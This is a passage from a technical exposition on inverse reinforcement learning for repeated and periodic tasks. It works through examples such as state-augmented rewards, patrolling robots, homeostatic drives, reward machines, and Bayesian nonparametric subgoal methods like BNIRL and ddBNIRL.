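Recording the past in the state fixes both cases, because the condition then no longer treats "go left after a left loop" and "go left after a right loop" as the same future. But if the state is the whole history, every preference that meets the first four conditions has a Markovian reward, so the existence of a suitable state description shows little. The view becomes interesting when it needs only a small addition to the state that can be justified on other grounds.

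### Paying for the move

For the simple loop, the reward can depend on the action without any change to the state definition. The agent on the four-state ring could receive a reward of 1 for each clockwise step and 0 for any other action. With $\gamma = 0.9$, circling clockwise is then worth 10 from any starting state. Staying or reversing for one step and then circling is worth 9, so circling from the start is the only optimal behaviour.

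The softmax choice model with $\alpha = 2$ gives each clockwise step the probability

$$P(\text{clockwise}) = \frac{e^{20}}{e^{20} + 2e^{18}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2e^{-2}} \approx 0.787$$

Three laps take twelve steps, so their probability under the reward for clockwise steps is $0.787^{12} \approx 0.056$. Under a flat reward, it is $(1/3)^{12} \approx 0.0000019$, and no state-based reward gives a higher probability. The reward for clockwise steps therefore makes three laps about 30,000 times more likely than any state-based reward can.

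That comparison is a little unfair because the reward was chosen after seeing the demonstration, which risks the overfitting that worried Ramachandran and Amir. A learner that doesn't know which action the agent likes might consider every reward that gives 1 for exactly one action in each state. There are $3^4 = 81$ of these, and only one rewards clockwise steps everywhere. Averaging over all 81 gives a fairer test.

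| Laps seen | Clockwise payment, compared with flat reward | Average over all 81 rewards, compared with flat reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 times better | equally good |
| 2 | about 970 times better | 14 times better |
| 3 | about 30,000 times better | about 380 times better |

After one lap the learner has no reason to prefer this family of rewards, because it has seen only one choice in each state, and some reward in the family would have fitted any other choice equally well. The agent's repeated choices on the second and third laps provide the evidence. More repetition makes this learner more confident that the agent likes going clockwise, whereas it made a state-based learner more confident that the agent wanted nothing.

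An action-based reward can still fit an agent's behavior without explaining it. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, we can assign a reward of 1 to that action and 0 to all others, but this reward only restates the policy. A reward explains more if a few rules cover many states.

The patrolling guards in Arora and Doshi's survey are a practical example of such rules. In *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions* (Bogert and Doshi, 2014), two wheeled robots patrolled hallways in cycles. A third robot watched from a side room through an open door, then tried to reach a goal without either patroller spotting it.

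In their model, a patroller's state is its grid cell and the direction it faces. It can move forward one cell, stop, turn left or right, or turn around, and each action has a 33% chance of being replaced by another. Direction matters because a robot going up and down a corridor passes through each cell both ways. If the state were only its location, the demonstration would contain conflicting actions for the same state. Including direction makes the patrol a simple loop through the states.

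A reward that depends only on cell and direction is not enough, because the patrollers can stop and, by the same argument as on the ring, this reward would make stopping as good as moving on. In the smaller of their two environments, Bogert and Doshi therefore use a reward with one feature for any action that takes the robot out of its cell, and a separate feature for turning around at each location. They set the patrollers' weights to reward moving along the hallways and turning around just past the corners, and to penalise turning around halfway.

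The watching robot uses a maximum-entropy method to look for weights that match the features it can observe, then computes each patroller's policy and projects it forward to plan a route. Bogert and Doshi also model what happens when the patrollers meet in a narrow corridor, where one may stop while the other sidesteps. Modelling these encounters made the predicted behaviour significantly more accurate in simulation. The watcher's success rate in reaching the goal unseen never went much above 60% overall, but after about 350 seconds of watching, it matched the rate of a robot that knew the patrollers' policies in advance. With physical robots, the success rate also rose to about 60% when the watcher could see roughly a tenth of the cells.

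The robots learned enough about a periodic task to exploit it, with one fixed reward per patroller. But Bogert and Doshi built the patrollers' reward from the same features that they gave the learner. Their results are therefore good evidence that IRL can find a reward's weights when its form is already known, but not much evidence about how to find the form. Later work on patrols used much the same design. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017) again uses location and orientation as the state and has features for moving forward and for U-turns. It adds a microphone so that the intruder can hear a patroller it can't see. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) processes observations of a patrol as they arrive, and learns about as well as the batch method and up to four times faster.

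### Batteries, thirst and other resources

Some agents alternate between locations because they run out of a resource. For example, a robot might have a workshop and a charging dock. A full battery lasts for two steps of work, and one step at the dock refills it. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each step in the workshop with charge left, and 0 otherwise. At every step, it chooses where to spend the next one.

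With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that has just arrived in the workshop with a full battery gets a discounted return of about 7.0 by repeatedly working for two steps and recharging for one. It gets 5.3 if it recharges after every step of work, and 1.9 if it never recharges. So the robot keeps repeating the cycle workshop, workshop, dock under a fixed reward.

Someone who sees only the robot's location sees an alternating task, because the robot sometimes stays in the workshop and sometimes leaves. Any stationary policy based on location alone has the same action probabilities at both workshop steps, so it gives each round a probability of at most $\frac12 \times \frac12 = 0.25$. When the state includes the battery level, the softmax choice model at $\alpha = 2$ gives each round a probability of 0.39.

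This reward depends only on the state, but the proof for the ring doesn't apply to it because the robot cannot stay in the best state, which is "in the workshop with a full battery". Working there drains the battery, so the robot's state changes even if it stands still.

Theories of animal motivation use the same idea. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe an animal's internal condition $H$ by quantities such as glucose and body temperature, each with an ideal level $h_i^*$. The animal's *drive* is a measure of its distance from the ideal, and its reward at each step is the reduction in drive:

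$$D(H) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^n}, \qquad r_t = D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$$

The animal learns over states that include its surroundings and its internal condition. Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$, which makes food more rewarding to a hungrier animal. If $n = 4$ and $m = 3$, and an animal is 3 units short of water and 1 unit short of food, a unit of water reduces its drive by about 1.8 and a unit of food by about 0.02. These reductions are the rewards, and they swap if the shortages do. An animal that travels between a water hole and a feeding ground can therefore have one unchanging reward function.

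Discounting matters more here than it did on the ring. Over a full cycle of getting thirsty and drinking, the increases and reductions in drive add up to zero, however thirsty the animal became. An animal that didn't discount would have no reason to prefer a short cycle to one in which it became dangerously thirsty. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also minimizes the discounted deviations from the ideal.

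One of their test cases is about anticipation rather than alternation. In an earlier experiment, animals received daily injections of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. The drop in temperature faded over eight days. When the cue came without ethanol on the ninth day, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents with a drive to keep their temperature steady also learned to warm themselves at the cue. This supports including internal condition in the state, but the modellers supplied the drive function and derived the behaviour from it, whereas IRL has to infer the drive function from behaviour. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* lists observing the drive function as a remaining challenge.

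### A clock in the state

Many periodic tasks have no obvious resource that runs down. For these, a simple alternative is to add a clock to the state and let the reward depend on the time within a period of length $T$, as $R(s, t \bmod T)$. On the ring, $T = 4$ and the reward is 1 for being in state 1 at time 1, state 2 at time 2, and so on. An agent that starts in the state matching the clock and steps clockwise gets a reward of 1 at every step.

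This works as long as moves never fail. If each move instead succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was, only $0.7^4 \approx 24\%$ of four-step laps finish on time. An agent that ignores the clock and keeps trying to step clockwise falls further behind with each failure. After a dozen steps, the probability that it is in the state rewarded at that time is only about one quarter, the same as chance.

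After one failed move, an agent that did care about the clock couldn't catch up by going clockwise, because the clock also advances by one at every step. Its best option would be to step backwards and then wait for the clock to come round to it. A guard who stumbled on a patrol wouldn't do this. Under the clock reward, a demonstrator who carries on after a stumble appears to make one mistake after another.

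The counted task has the same problem. Rewarding clockwise moves for the first twelve steps and staying put afterwards produces three laps if every move succeeds. If each move succeeds only 70% of the time, the agent completes all three laps just 1.4% of the time and usually stops partway round.

Bogert and Doshi's patrollers fail at about this rate, and the model leaves time out of their state. A patroller needs only its position and the direction it faces. The model includes time in the state of the watching robot, whose reward depends on time because it has to avoid particular cells at particular moments.

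A clock does belong in the state if the demonstrator follows one, as a bus driver with a timetable does. Human routines often follow the clock only partly. For example, when people eat lunch can depend on both the time and whether they have finished what they were doing. *Modeling and Understanding Human Routine Behavior* (2016) treats a routine as a set of actions that people take in the situations that trigger them. These routines range from the structure of a whole day to the way someone drives through an intersection. The paper reports that its models of routines from two datasets predict people's actions and agree with earlier findings about them. A situation can include the time, the place or what the person has just done, so this kind of model can combine clocks with other cues. Much of its explanation of a routine then depends on what the modeler includes in a situation.

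Other researchers have modelled daily life with IRL too. *Analyzing Sensor-Based Individual and Population Behavior Patterns via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses smart-home sensor data to infer residents' routines. *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies sequences of activities and trips.

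### Remembering the last place reached

The clock drifts because it advances whether or not the agent makes progress. A memory that changes only when the agent reaches the next place on its route doesn't have this problem. On the ring, let the state be $(s, m)$, where $s$ is the agent's current position and $m$ is the last place it reached in the correct order before that. The agent earns a reward of 1 when $s = m+1$, and $m$ then changes to $s$. Staying there earns nothing more, so the agent has to continue to the next place.

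If moves succeed with probability 0.7, a lap takes about 5.7 steps on average instead of 4. Failed moves delay the agent but never put it out of sequence, and the best response to one is to try again.

The same approach works for the figure of eight, where the memory only has to record the last loop. The agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing right after a left loop or left after a right loop. With $\alpha = 2$, each correct choice has probability $e^2/(e^2+1) \approx 0.88$, so ten alternating choices in a row have probability 0.28. Without the memory, the highest probability under any Markovian reward was 1/1024, so the memory makes the demonstration about 290 times more probable.

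For the counted task, the memory can hold the number of finished laps. Three laps on the ring need a count from 0 to 3, which turns the four original states into 16. Ten laps need 44 states. These numbers are still small, but the analyst has to decide in advance that the agent is counting laps and choose a highest count.

### Knowing what to add

Each of these repairs depended on the analyst understanding the task well enough to know that the battery, the clock or the last loop belonged in the state. Abel and colleagues encountered the same difficulty from the designer's side. They assume that the designer knows the states the agent uses, and they list dropping that assumption as future work.

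A learner can only discover what the agent likes if its state description leaves out enough for situations to recur, so putting everything into the state and letting the data decide doesn't work. The family of 81 rewards on the ring shows why. Suppose the state includes a clock that never resets, so that no state occurs twice, and the learner again considers every reward that assigns 1 to one action in each state. It sees exactly one choice per state, as it did in the first lap. On average, these rewards then explain the demonstration exactly as well as a flat reward, whether the agent does one lap or a thousand.

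So the addition has to be small, and ideally an algorithm would find it. *Detecting Hidden Triggers* (Hyde and Santos, 2024) gives an algorithm for a related problem, in which an ordinary reinforcement learner receives rewards that depend on its history. The algorithm looks for conflicts, cases where the same action in the same state led to the same next state but a different reward. Something the state leaves out must explain the difference. The algorithm then assigns each step of the recorded traces to a memory state so that all the conflicts disappear. It starts with two memory states and adds another whenever it finds no solution. Among solutions of the same size, it chooses the one with the fewest events that change the memory. The result is a *reward machine*, a small state machine that tracks progress and gives rewards accordingly.

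One test task is to patrol four rooms, A, B, C and D, in that order. Without being told that rooms mattered, the algorithm found the correct four memory states from about 44 traces, and the learner then performed the patrol optimally. The computation took about 12,000 seconds in total, compared with a tenth of a second for a simpler task of bringing coffee to an office.

To save time, Hyde and Santos also assume that the memory never returns to an earlier state. This is harmless for one round of the rooms. For a patrol that repeats the round, the algorithm would have to add new memory states for each round in the traces, so it would describe a repeated task as one long sequence.

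The larger obstacle for IRL is that the method relies on seeing the rewards, and a second set of experiments suggests how much. In a task about cooking and eating breakfast, the algorithm needed about 4 seconds of solving time when the learner received rewards along the way, and about 1,100 seconds when it received the same total only at the end. In a harder version, it took about 150 seconds with the intermediate rewards, and without them it had found no stable solution after more than 27 hours.

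An IRL learner sees only actions, not rewards, but it can look for conflicts between them, such as an agent that goes left at the crossing on one visit and right on the next. When rewards are deterministic, as Hyde and Santos assume, two different rewards for the same step prove that the state is missing information, but two different actions in the same state don't, because an agent that is indifferent or makes mistakes produces them too. Hyde and Santos suggest applying the idea to IRL, where it might uncover abstractions that a decision-maker uses, but leave that to future work.

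## Dividing the demonstration among subgoals

When an agent goes left at a crossing on one visit and right on the next, an analyst can explain both choices with a single reward by adding memory to the state. Michini and How instead leave the state unchanged and suppose that the agent was heading for a different place on each visit. Their method, Bayesian nonparametric IRL (BNIRL), gives each part of the demonstration its own very simple reward and infers how the demonstration divides into parts.

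Their reasons are mostly computational. A single reward for complicated behaviour has to be complicated itself, so a learner must search a larger space, and it must solve the MDP again for every candidate it tests. On a grid of 400 squares, a state-based reward has 400 numbers. If someone cut the demonstration into suitable pieces, a reward at one square might be enough to explain each piece. BNIRL does the cutting automatically, and the analyst doesn't have to know how many pieces there are. ("Nonparametric" here means that the number of pieces can grow with the data.)

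### Subgoals and the Chinese restaurant process

In the basic version, a subgoal is a single state $g$. Its reward is a positive constant $c$ at $g$ and zero everywhere else. A second version uses a set of states with identical features, such as all squares at a given distance from a landmark. In both versions, the softmax choice model gives the likelihood $P(a \mid s, g)$ that an agent heading for $g$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, using the subgoal's reward in place of a general one.

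Each observed state-action pair $i$ has a label $z_i$ that assigns it to a group, and each group $j$ has one subgoal $g_j$. The pairs in a group don't have to be consecutive, so if an agent visits the same place on each of five laps, all the steps towards it can belong to one group.

The learner needs a prior over groupings that doesn't fix the number of groups. Michini and How use the Chinese restaurant process, which takes its name from a story about customers entering a restaurant with an unlimited number of tables. The first customer sits at the first table. Each later customer joins an occupied table with probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table with probability proportional to a constant $\eta$, called the concentration. If $n_j$ of the first $i-1$ customers are at table $j$, the probabilities for customer $i$ are

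$$P(\text{join table } j) = \frac{n_j}{i-1+\eta}, \qquad P(\text{new table}) = \frac{\eta}{i-1+\eta}$$

Large groups tend to grow, and a small $\eta$ keeps the number of groups low. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, gives the expected number of groups for $N$ pairs as roughly $\eta \log N$. For 170 pairs and $\eta = 1$, that is about five.

Multiplying these probabilities over all $N$ customers gives the probability of a whole grouping with $J$ groups:

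$$P(z) = \frac{\eta^{J}\,\prod_{j=1}^{J}(n_j-1)!}{\eta(\eta+1)\cdots(\eta+N-1)}$$

This formula depends only on the sizes of the groups, so the order in which the customers arrive makes no difference. This property, called exchangeability, makes the computation much easier, but it also causes BNIRL's main weakness.

The full model combines the likelihood, the prior over groupings and a prior $P(g)$ over the location of each subgoal:

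$$P(a, z, g \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(a_i \mid s_i, g_{z_i}) \;\cdot\; P(z) \;\cdot\; \prod_{j=1}^{J} P(g_j)$$

The likelihood is high when every pair has a subgoal that predicts its action. The likelihood alone would allow a separate subgoal for every step, each at the square the agent moved to next, which would fit almost any demonstration. The other two factors make this explanation improbable because they favour a few large groups. Šošić and colleagues point out that the model generates only actions, although Michini and How describe it as generating state-action pairs. It takes the visited states as given, hence the condition on $s$ above.

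Michini and How also restrict the candidate subgoals to states in the demonstration. This assumes that the demonstrator eventually reached each subgoal, though not necessarily by the best route. BNIRL can then compute the Q-values for every candidate before it starts searching, and never has to solve the MDP again.

### How the algorithm finds the groups

Even ten pairs can form 115,975 groupings, so the algorithm samples from the posterior instead of checking every grouping. It uses Gibbs sampling, which redraws one unknown at a time from its probability distribution given the current values of the others. After enough rounds, the draws follow the joint posterior of the groupings and the subgoals.

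One step redraws the label of a single pair. Since order doesn't matter, the algorithm can treat this pair as the last customer to arrive:

$$P(z_i = j \mid \text{everything else}) \propto \underbrace{P(z_i = j \mid z_{-i})}_{\text{restaurant process}} \; \underbrace{P(a_i \mid s_i, g_j)}_{\text{likelihood}}$$

Here $z_{-i}$ means the labels of all the other pairs. To consider a new group, the algorithm draws a subgoal for it from $P(g)$.

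Suppose ten other pairs form groups of six and four, and $\eta = 1$. The observed action has probability 0.9 under the larger group's subgoal, 0.1 under the smaller group's, and 0.3 under the subgoal drawn for a new group.

| Choice | Prior weight | Likelihood | Product | Probability after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of six | 6/11 | 0.9 | 0.491 | 0.885 |
| Group of four | 4/11 | 0.1 | 0.036 | 0.066 |
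| New group | 1/11 | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.049 |

The algorithm then picks a group at random with these probabilities. The pair will probably join the group of six, but it occasionally joins a different one, which lets the sampler move away from a bad grouping.

The other step redraws the subgoal of a group, given the pairs $I_j$ that currently belong to it:

$$P(g_j \mid z, O) \propto P(g_j)\prod_{i \in I_j} P(a_i \mid s_i, g_j)$$

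The 2012 paper prints a sum here, probably as a misprint for a product. The paper assumes that the actions are independent once their subgoals are known, so their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. The corresponding formula in Šošić and colleagues' extension of BNIRL has a product.

Adding the action probabilities can favour a different subgoal from multiplying them. Suppose a group contains three actions, which have probabilities 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 under one candidate subgoal and 0.5 each under another. The sums are 1.81 and 1.5, which favour the first candidate even though it makes the third action very unlikely. The products are 0.0081 and 0.125, which favour the second by about 15 to 1. Adding also fails to accumulate evidence across actions. If every action in a group has probability 0.9 under one subgoal and 0.3 under another, the ratio of the sums is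 3 however many actions there are, while the ratio of the products is about 59,000 after ten actions.

Michini and How prove that, as the number of iterations grows, the most probable sample approaches the most probable combination of groups and subgoals. Their theorem assumes that the model generated the demonstrations, so it supports the sampling procedure but not the idea that real demonstrators act as the model describes.

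### The number of subgoals depends on the assumed competence

The analyst's choice of $\alpha$, the confidence in the demonstrator's competence, can determine the number of subgoals, even though the analyst doesn't set that number directly. For example, with $\gamma = 0.5$, $\eta = 1$, $c = 1$ and a uniform prior over the four possible subgoals, one explanation of three clockwise laps of the ring puts all twelve steps in a single group with a subgoal at state 2. Another uses four groups of three steps, where each step's subgoal is the next state.

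The prior probability is 1/12 for the single group and about 1 in 30 million for the four groups. With $\alpha = 2$, the four subgoals predict the steps much better, but not by enough to offset their lower prior, so the single group is about 15,000 times more probable overall. More laps would widen this gap because each extra step needs its own label. With $\alpha = 10$, mistakes are rare under the model, and the four groups become about a billion times more probable than the single one.

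Michini found the same pattern with a later version of the method, using demonstrations of a remote-controlled car making turns of three different radii. Low values of $\alpha$ gave one subgoal, middling values about three, and high values more. The more skilled a learner assumes the demonstrator to be, the more it treats deviations as intentional rather than as mistakes.

Šošić and colleagues add that $\alpha$ has no fixed meaning in this model. Multiplying the subgoal reward $c$ by five multiplies all the Q-values by five, which has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by five, although the task is no harder or easier. They also show that the softmax can put subgoals in odd places. When an agent on a grid walks straight up, its goal is presumably above it, near the line of its path, but the softmax model gives high probability to the upper border and corners. This is because an agent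 in a corner bounces off the walls and is likely to return there repeatedly, which raises the value of a reward there. Šošić and colleagues deal with both problems by rescaling the Q-values in each state.

The problem with corners is less serious in Michini and How's implementation of BNIRL, where a corner can be a subgoal only if the demonstrator visited it. That restriction is usually reasonable for a repeated task because the agent reaches the places it is going to. The problem of choosing $\alpha$ is harder to avoid.

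### The loop experiment

Michini and How tested BNIRL on a 20 by 20 grid with some walls. The agent could move in any of eight directions or stay still. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.7, and otherwise, according to Michini's thesis, in an adjacent direction. The discount factor was 0.99.

In a preliminary test, the demonstrator headed for three subgoals in turn, and the algorithm had found all three after 100 iterations. Some labels were still unsettled, because a step can be a good move towards more than one subgoal.

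For the loop, the demonstrator started at (10,1), in the middle of the bottom edge, and went to (19,9), (10,17), (2,9) and back to (10,1). It always took the best action towards its current subgoal and switched to the next only when it arrived. Michini and How generated five demonstrations and compared BNIRL, using both state subgoals and feature subgoals, with three single-reward methods: Abbeel and Ng's method, Maximum Margin Planning and Bayesian IRL.

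Policy loss was the number of observed state-action pairs where the learned policy's action differed from the demonstrator's, averaged over 25 runs. It did not converge for any of the three competing methods. Both versions of BNIRL performed almost exactly as well as in the earlier tests, and the most probable subgoals converged to the four true ones.

The published run times come from a different test, in which a single reward generated the data. That reward was a randomly weighted sum of six features, each measuring the distance from some square in horizontal plus vertical steps. The data consisted of five demonstrations of 15 actions each. All the methods reached the same policy loss, even though these data did not fit BNIRL's assumptions. The 2012 paper reports the start-up time and the time per iteration, and the thesis adds the number of iterations and the total run time.

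| Method | Start-up (seconds) | Per iteration (seconds) | Iterations | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNIRL | 15.3 | 0.21 | 10 | 17.4 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.42 | 1.65 | 10 | 16.9 |
| Maximum Margin Planning | 0.41 | 1.16 | 20 | 23.6 |
| Bayesian IRL | 0.56 | 3.27 | 105 | 344 |

BNIRL spends most of its time computing Q-values for the visited states, and each iteration after that is fast. Michini says he chose an example on which BNIRL and Abbeel and Ng's method would take about the same time, so the totals do not show that BNIRL is generally as fast. He expects it to be faster when the demonstration is short and has many subgoals, and slower when there is a lot of data and only one goal. In *Scalable Reward Learning from Demonstration*, Michini, Cutler and How (2013) modified the algorithm so that it no longer needs optimal value functions or a discrete grid.

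### What the loop did and didn't test

The loop data came from an agent that pursued one subgoal after another. BNIRL assumes this behavior, and the competing methods rule it out. Michini and How acknowledge this but argue that the data still resemble a common robotics task. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the sampler finds subgoals when they exist, but weaker evidence that an agent on a loop must have several rewards.

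Policy loss also measures how well a method fits the demonstration rather than how well it predicts actions. BNIRL uses the observed action to choose the label of each pair, so it can assign an action that conflicts with one subgoal to another, while a single-reward method has to fit every action with the same reward.

The features also handicapped any method that relied on them. Michini and How placed one distance feature at each of the four subgoals. A weighted sum of these distances always has the form $f(x) + h(y)$, where $x$ is the column and $y$ is the row. Suppose it gives all four subgoals the same reward $M$. The centre (10,9) and the outer square (19,17) lie in the same two columns and two rows as the subgoals (19,9) and (10,17), so their rewards also add up to $2M$, and at least one of them is $M$ or more. The features therefore can't make the four subgoals better than every other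 square, let alone explain why the agent travels between them.

Letting the competing methods choose any reward for each square wouldn't have helped, because the demonstrator was allowed to stay put. As on the ring, a reward on states could make the circuit no better than staying somewhere on it. The comparison would have been more informative if it had included a method with an action-based reward.

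Michini and How write that a single reward could explain the loop only if it were much more complex, for instance "by including temporal elements". For this particular loop, Šošić and colleagues are right that many rewards on state-action pairs could explain it instead. The demonstrator goes once round a diamond-shaped circuit, so it leaves nearly every square by one action. The exceptions are squares near a turning point, where a slip can put the agent on the same square both before and after it reaches the subgoal. A reward of 1 for the usual action in each square would reproduce almost the whole route without depending on time.

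They are also right that this is wordy. Without slips, the circuit takes at least 34 moves, so it would need about 34 rewards, compared with BNIRL's four subgoals. But BNIRL also needs a label for every observed pair, which makes at least 170 labels over the five demonstrations. Much of its explanation of the route is therefore in the labels rather than in the four subgoal locations.

Michini and How are right about alternating and counted tasks, because a single reward for these tasks needs a memory. "Temporal" is slightly misleading, since the memory doesn't have to be a clock.

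BNIRL assigns subgoals to individual state-action pairs, not to states, so it can fit the conflicting actions in these tasks without a memory. On the figure of eight, (X, left) can belong to a group with a subgoal on the left loop and (X, right) to a group with a subgoal on the right. The loop experiment hardly used this ability. A trial in Michini's thesis used it more. A person moved a hand-held quadrotor at random between the corners of a square, and the algorithm identified the four corners.

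### Shuffling the demonstration

Shuffling the state-action pairs in a demonstration would not change the subgoals BNIRL infers or their probabilities. Šošić and colleagues consider this the method's central limitation because the inferred subgoals give no reasonable way to predict what the agent will do next.

In the figure of eight, shuffling the choices discards the order of the turns. Suppose the learner considers only the six choices at the crossing and has correctly put the left turns in one group and the right turns in another. With $\eta = 1$, the prior probability of this grouping is $2!\,2!/6! = 1/180$ whether the agent alternates or takes three lefts followed by three rights. For the seventh choice, the model gives each existing group a probability of 3/7 and a new group 1/7, although someone watching the alternating agent would expect it to go left next, since it has just gone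 right.

Michini and How do offer a rule for predicting an action in a given state. It selects the most probable group for that state after adding up over all the actions the agent might take. But under any subgoal $g_j$, the probabilities of all the actions add up to one:

$$\sum_a P(z = j)\,P(a \mid s, g_j) = P(z = j)$$

Šošić and colleagues point out that the state drops out of the calculation, leaving only the size of the group. With groups of six and four, the rule picks the larger group's subgoal in every state, even when the agent is already there.

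Averaging over the groups instead of picking the largest doesn't solve the problem. Suppose BNIRL has correctly identified the four subgoals on the ring from three laps, using $\alpha = 10$. Each observed clockwise step has a probability of about 0.99 under its assigned subgoal. But to predict a new step from state 1, the model has to average over all four subgoals with equal weight. The best step is clockwise if the subgoal is state 2, anticlockwise if it is state 4, either direction if it is state 3, and staying if it is state 1. The averaged probabilities are 0.37 for clockwise, 0.37 for anticlockwise and 0.26 for staying. The inferred subgoals therefore contain no information about the direction of the laps, and observing more laps doesn't change the prediction.

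Ignoring order also makes it harder to tell a slip from a change of goal. In the example with groups of six and four, suppose the agent makes one odd step in the middle of a long run towards the first subgoal. The step has a probability of 0.1 under that subgoal, 0.9 under the other, and again 0.3 under a new one. The algorithm assigns the step to the group of four with probability $3.6/4.5 = 0.8$. It does not take into account that the steps immediately before and after all belong to the group of six, which most observers would take as a sign of a slip.

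Exchangeability also has advantages. Michini and How point out that their result doesn't depend on where each demonstration starts, so an agent that returns to its starting point needs no special treatment. The method can also use pairs without any record of when they occurred. When Michini applied a later version to a recording of a person driving a remote-controlled car, consecutive stretches of driving mostly ended up in the same group, even though nothing in the prior encouraged this. When the actions clearly point to one subgoal, the likelihood can be enough to group them sensibly without using their order. Ignoring the order matters most when several subgoals fit an action about equally well, or when the goal is to predict which subgoal comes next.

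Hidden Markov models and Šošić and colleagues' own extension of BNIRL use the order of the steps during the inference itself.

### Following the subgoals in order

Michini and How (2012) briefly mention a simpler reply to the criticism, which is to find the subgoals with BNIRL and then visit them in the demonstrator's order. On their loop, a robot would go to (19,9), (10,17), (2,9) and then (10,1). According to Šošić and colleagues, *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning From Demonstration* (Michini, Walsh and colleagues, 2015) develops this waypoint method.

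The method turns each subgoal into an option, which consists of a policy, the set of states where the agent may start following it, and a rule for when to stop. In the continuous-space version in Michini's thesis, the agent may start an option near any demonstrated state in that subgoal's group. It then takes the best actions towards the subgoal and stops when it is close enough. On the figure of eight, the crossing belongs to both groups, so both options may start there, and the agent also needs the demonstrated order to choose between them.

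With that order, the method can reproduce all three kinds of repetition, at least for as long as the recording lasts. It also handles failed moves. The agent's position in the list of waypoints serves as a memory of its progress, so an agent that slips keeps heading for its current waypoint.

Šošić and colleagues raise four objections:

- **The order comes too late.** BNIRL has already formed the groups without it, so if a slip has produced a spurious subgoal, the list of waypoints will include it.
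- **The method needs a measure of distance.** It has to decide when the agent is near a subgoal. This is easy on a map but can be hard when the states are abstract, such as the configurations of a machine.
- **The recordings have to line up.** The method doesn't work with several unaligned demonstrations, for example from different experts, or with pairs whose times are unknown. This gives up one of the advantages of ignoring order in the first place.
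- **The agent has to reach its subgoals, or at least come close.** Otherwise there is no meaningful order of visits. Limiting subgoals to visited states ensures this, but can make the explanation longer. If two recordings both stop short of the same destination, the learner has to give each its own subgoal, where one unvisited subgoal would have explained both.

The last objection is weaker for loops and alternation, where the demonstrator reaches each place repeatedly. The first matters more there, because a long, repetitive recording gives the demonstrator many chances to make a mistake, and each spurious waypoint sends the robot somewhere the demonstrator never meant to go.

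A list of waypoints also doesn't specify what the robot should do after reaching the last one. Three laps of the ring, with a subgoal at every state, give a list of twelve. A robot that follows the list once will do three laps and stop, which is correct if the demonstrator intended exactly three. If the demonstrator would have kept circling, the robot should return to the top of the list. The subgoals and their order are the same in both cases, so the programmer has to decide separately whether the robot should stop or repeat.

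## Modelling when the demonstrator changes goal

BNIRL can find the places a demonstrator heads for, but it doesn't learn their order or what makes the demonstrator move from one to the next. A more ambitious approach treats a repeated task as a sequence of goals and jointly infers the goals and the changes between them.

Šošić and colleagues see only two plausible reasons for a rational agent to act differently on two visits to the same state, provided that it knows its environment and the environment's rules stay fixed. Either its reward has changed, or its decisions depend on something missing from the analyst's description of the state. Adding a battery level or a lap count to that description assumes a missing variable, whereas the models below assume a changing reward. These models differ mainly in what can trigger the change.

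### Grouping states or grouping moments

Šošić and colleagues use a distance-dependent version of the Chinese restaurant process. Instead of picking a table, each customer $i$ picks another customer $j$ to sit with, or sits alone:

$$P(c_i = j) \propto \begin{cases} \nu & \text{if } j = i \\ f(\Delta_{ij}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the distance from $i$ to $j$, $f$ is a score that falls with distance, and $\nu$ is the weight on sitting alone. Everyone connected by a chain of these choices ends up at the same table. Nearby customers therefore tend to share a table, and the order of the data can affect the grouping.

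In the spatial model, ddBNIRL-S, the customers are the states of the environment. The distance between two states is the expected number of steps an agent takes from one when trying to reach the other, so the distance measure doesn't have to be designed by hand. Each state belongs to one group and has one subgoal, so the model produces a single stationary policy, which also covers states the demonstrator never visited.

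In the temporal model, ddBNIRL-T, the customers are the observed state-action pairs, and the distance between two pairs is the time between them. Neighbouring moments tend to share a subgoal, but the same state can have different subgoals at different times.

BNIRL samples a subgoal for each group. Šošić and colleagues instead add up over all possible subgoals, which statisticians call collapsed sampling. The probability of the actions in a group $C$ becomes

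$$L(C) = \sum_g P(g) \prod_{i \in C} P(a_i \mid s_i, g)$$

The algorithm removes one customer's link at a time and draws a new one. A link within an existing group has its prior weight $f(\Delta_{ij})$. A link that would merge groups $C$ and $C'$ has the weight

$$f(\Delta_{ij}) \cdot \frac{L(C \cup C')}{L(C)\,L(C')}$$

The fraction is above 1 if one subgoal explains both groups well enough to justify merging them. Redrawing one link can move a whole block of states or moments, so the sampler explores groupings faster than one that relabels pairs one at a time.

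Suppose each of the ring's four states is in its own group, and the algorithm considers linking state 1 to state 2. Take $\gamma = 0.5$, $\alpha = 2$ and a uniform prior over subgoals, with the Q-values rescaled as Šošić and colleagues propose, so that the best action in each state scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The fraction is 0.97 after one clockwise lap, 0.69 after three and 0.06 after ten. More laps therefore make the algorithm more likely to keep the states apart, each with the next state as its subgoal, and the resulting policy circles clockwise. More laps had the opposite effect in BNIRL because each extra step needed its own label, whereas ddBNIRL-S needs only four links, however many laps the agent does.

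ddBNIRL-S can explain a simple loop that no single state-based reward can, by changing the subgoal whenever the agent enters a new region. Each subgoal has to lie outside the region it applies to, or the agent would reach it and stay there.

ddBNIRL-S fails on the alternating task because the crossing $X$ has only one subgoal, so the model's predictions there can be no better than chance. In the counted task, state 1 also has only one subgoal, so the model has to treat either the three departures or the final stop as mistakes.

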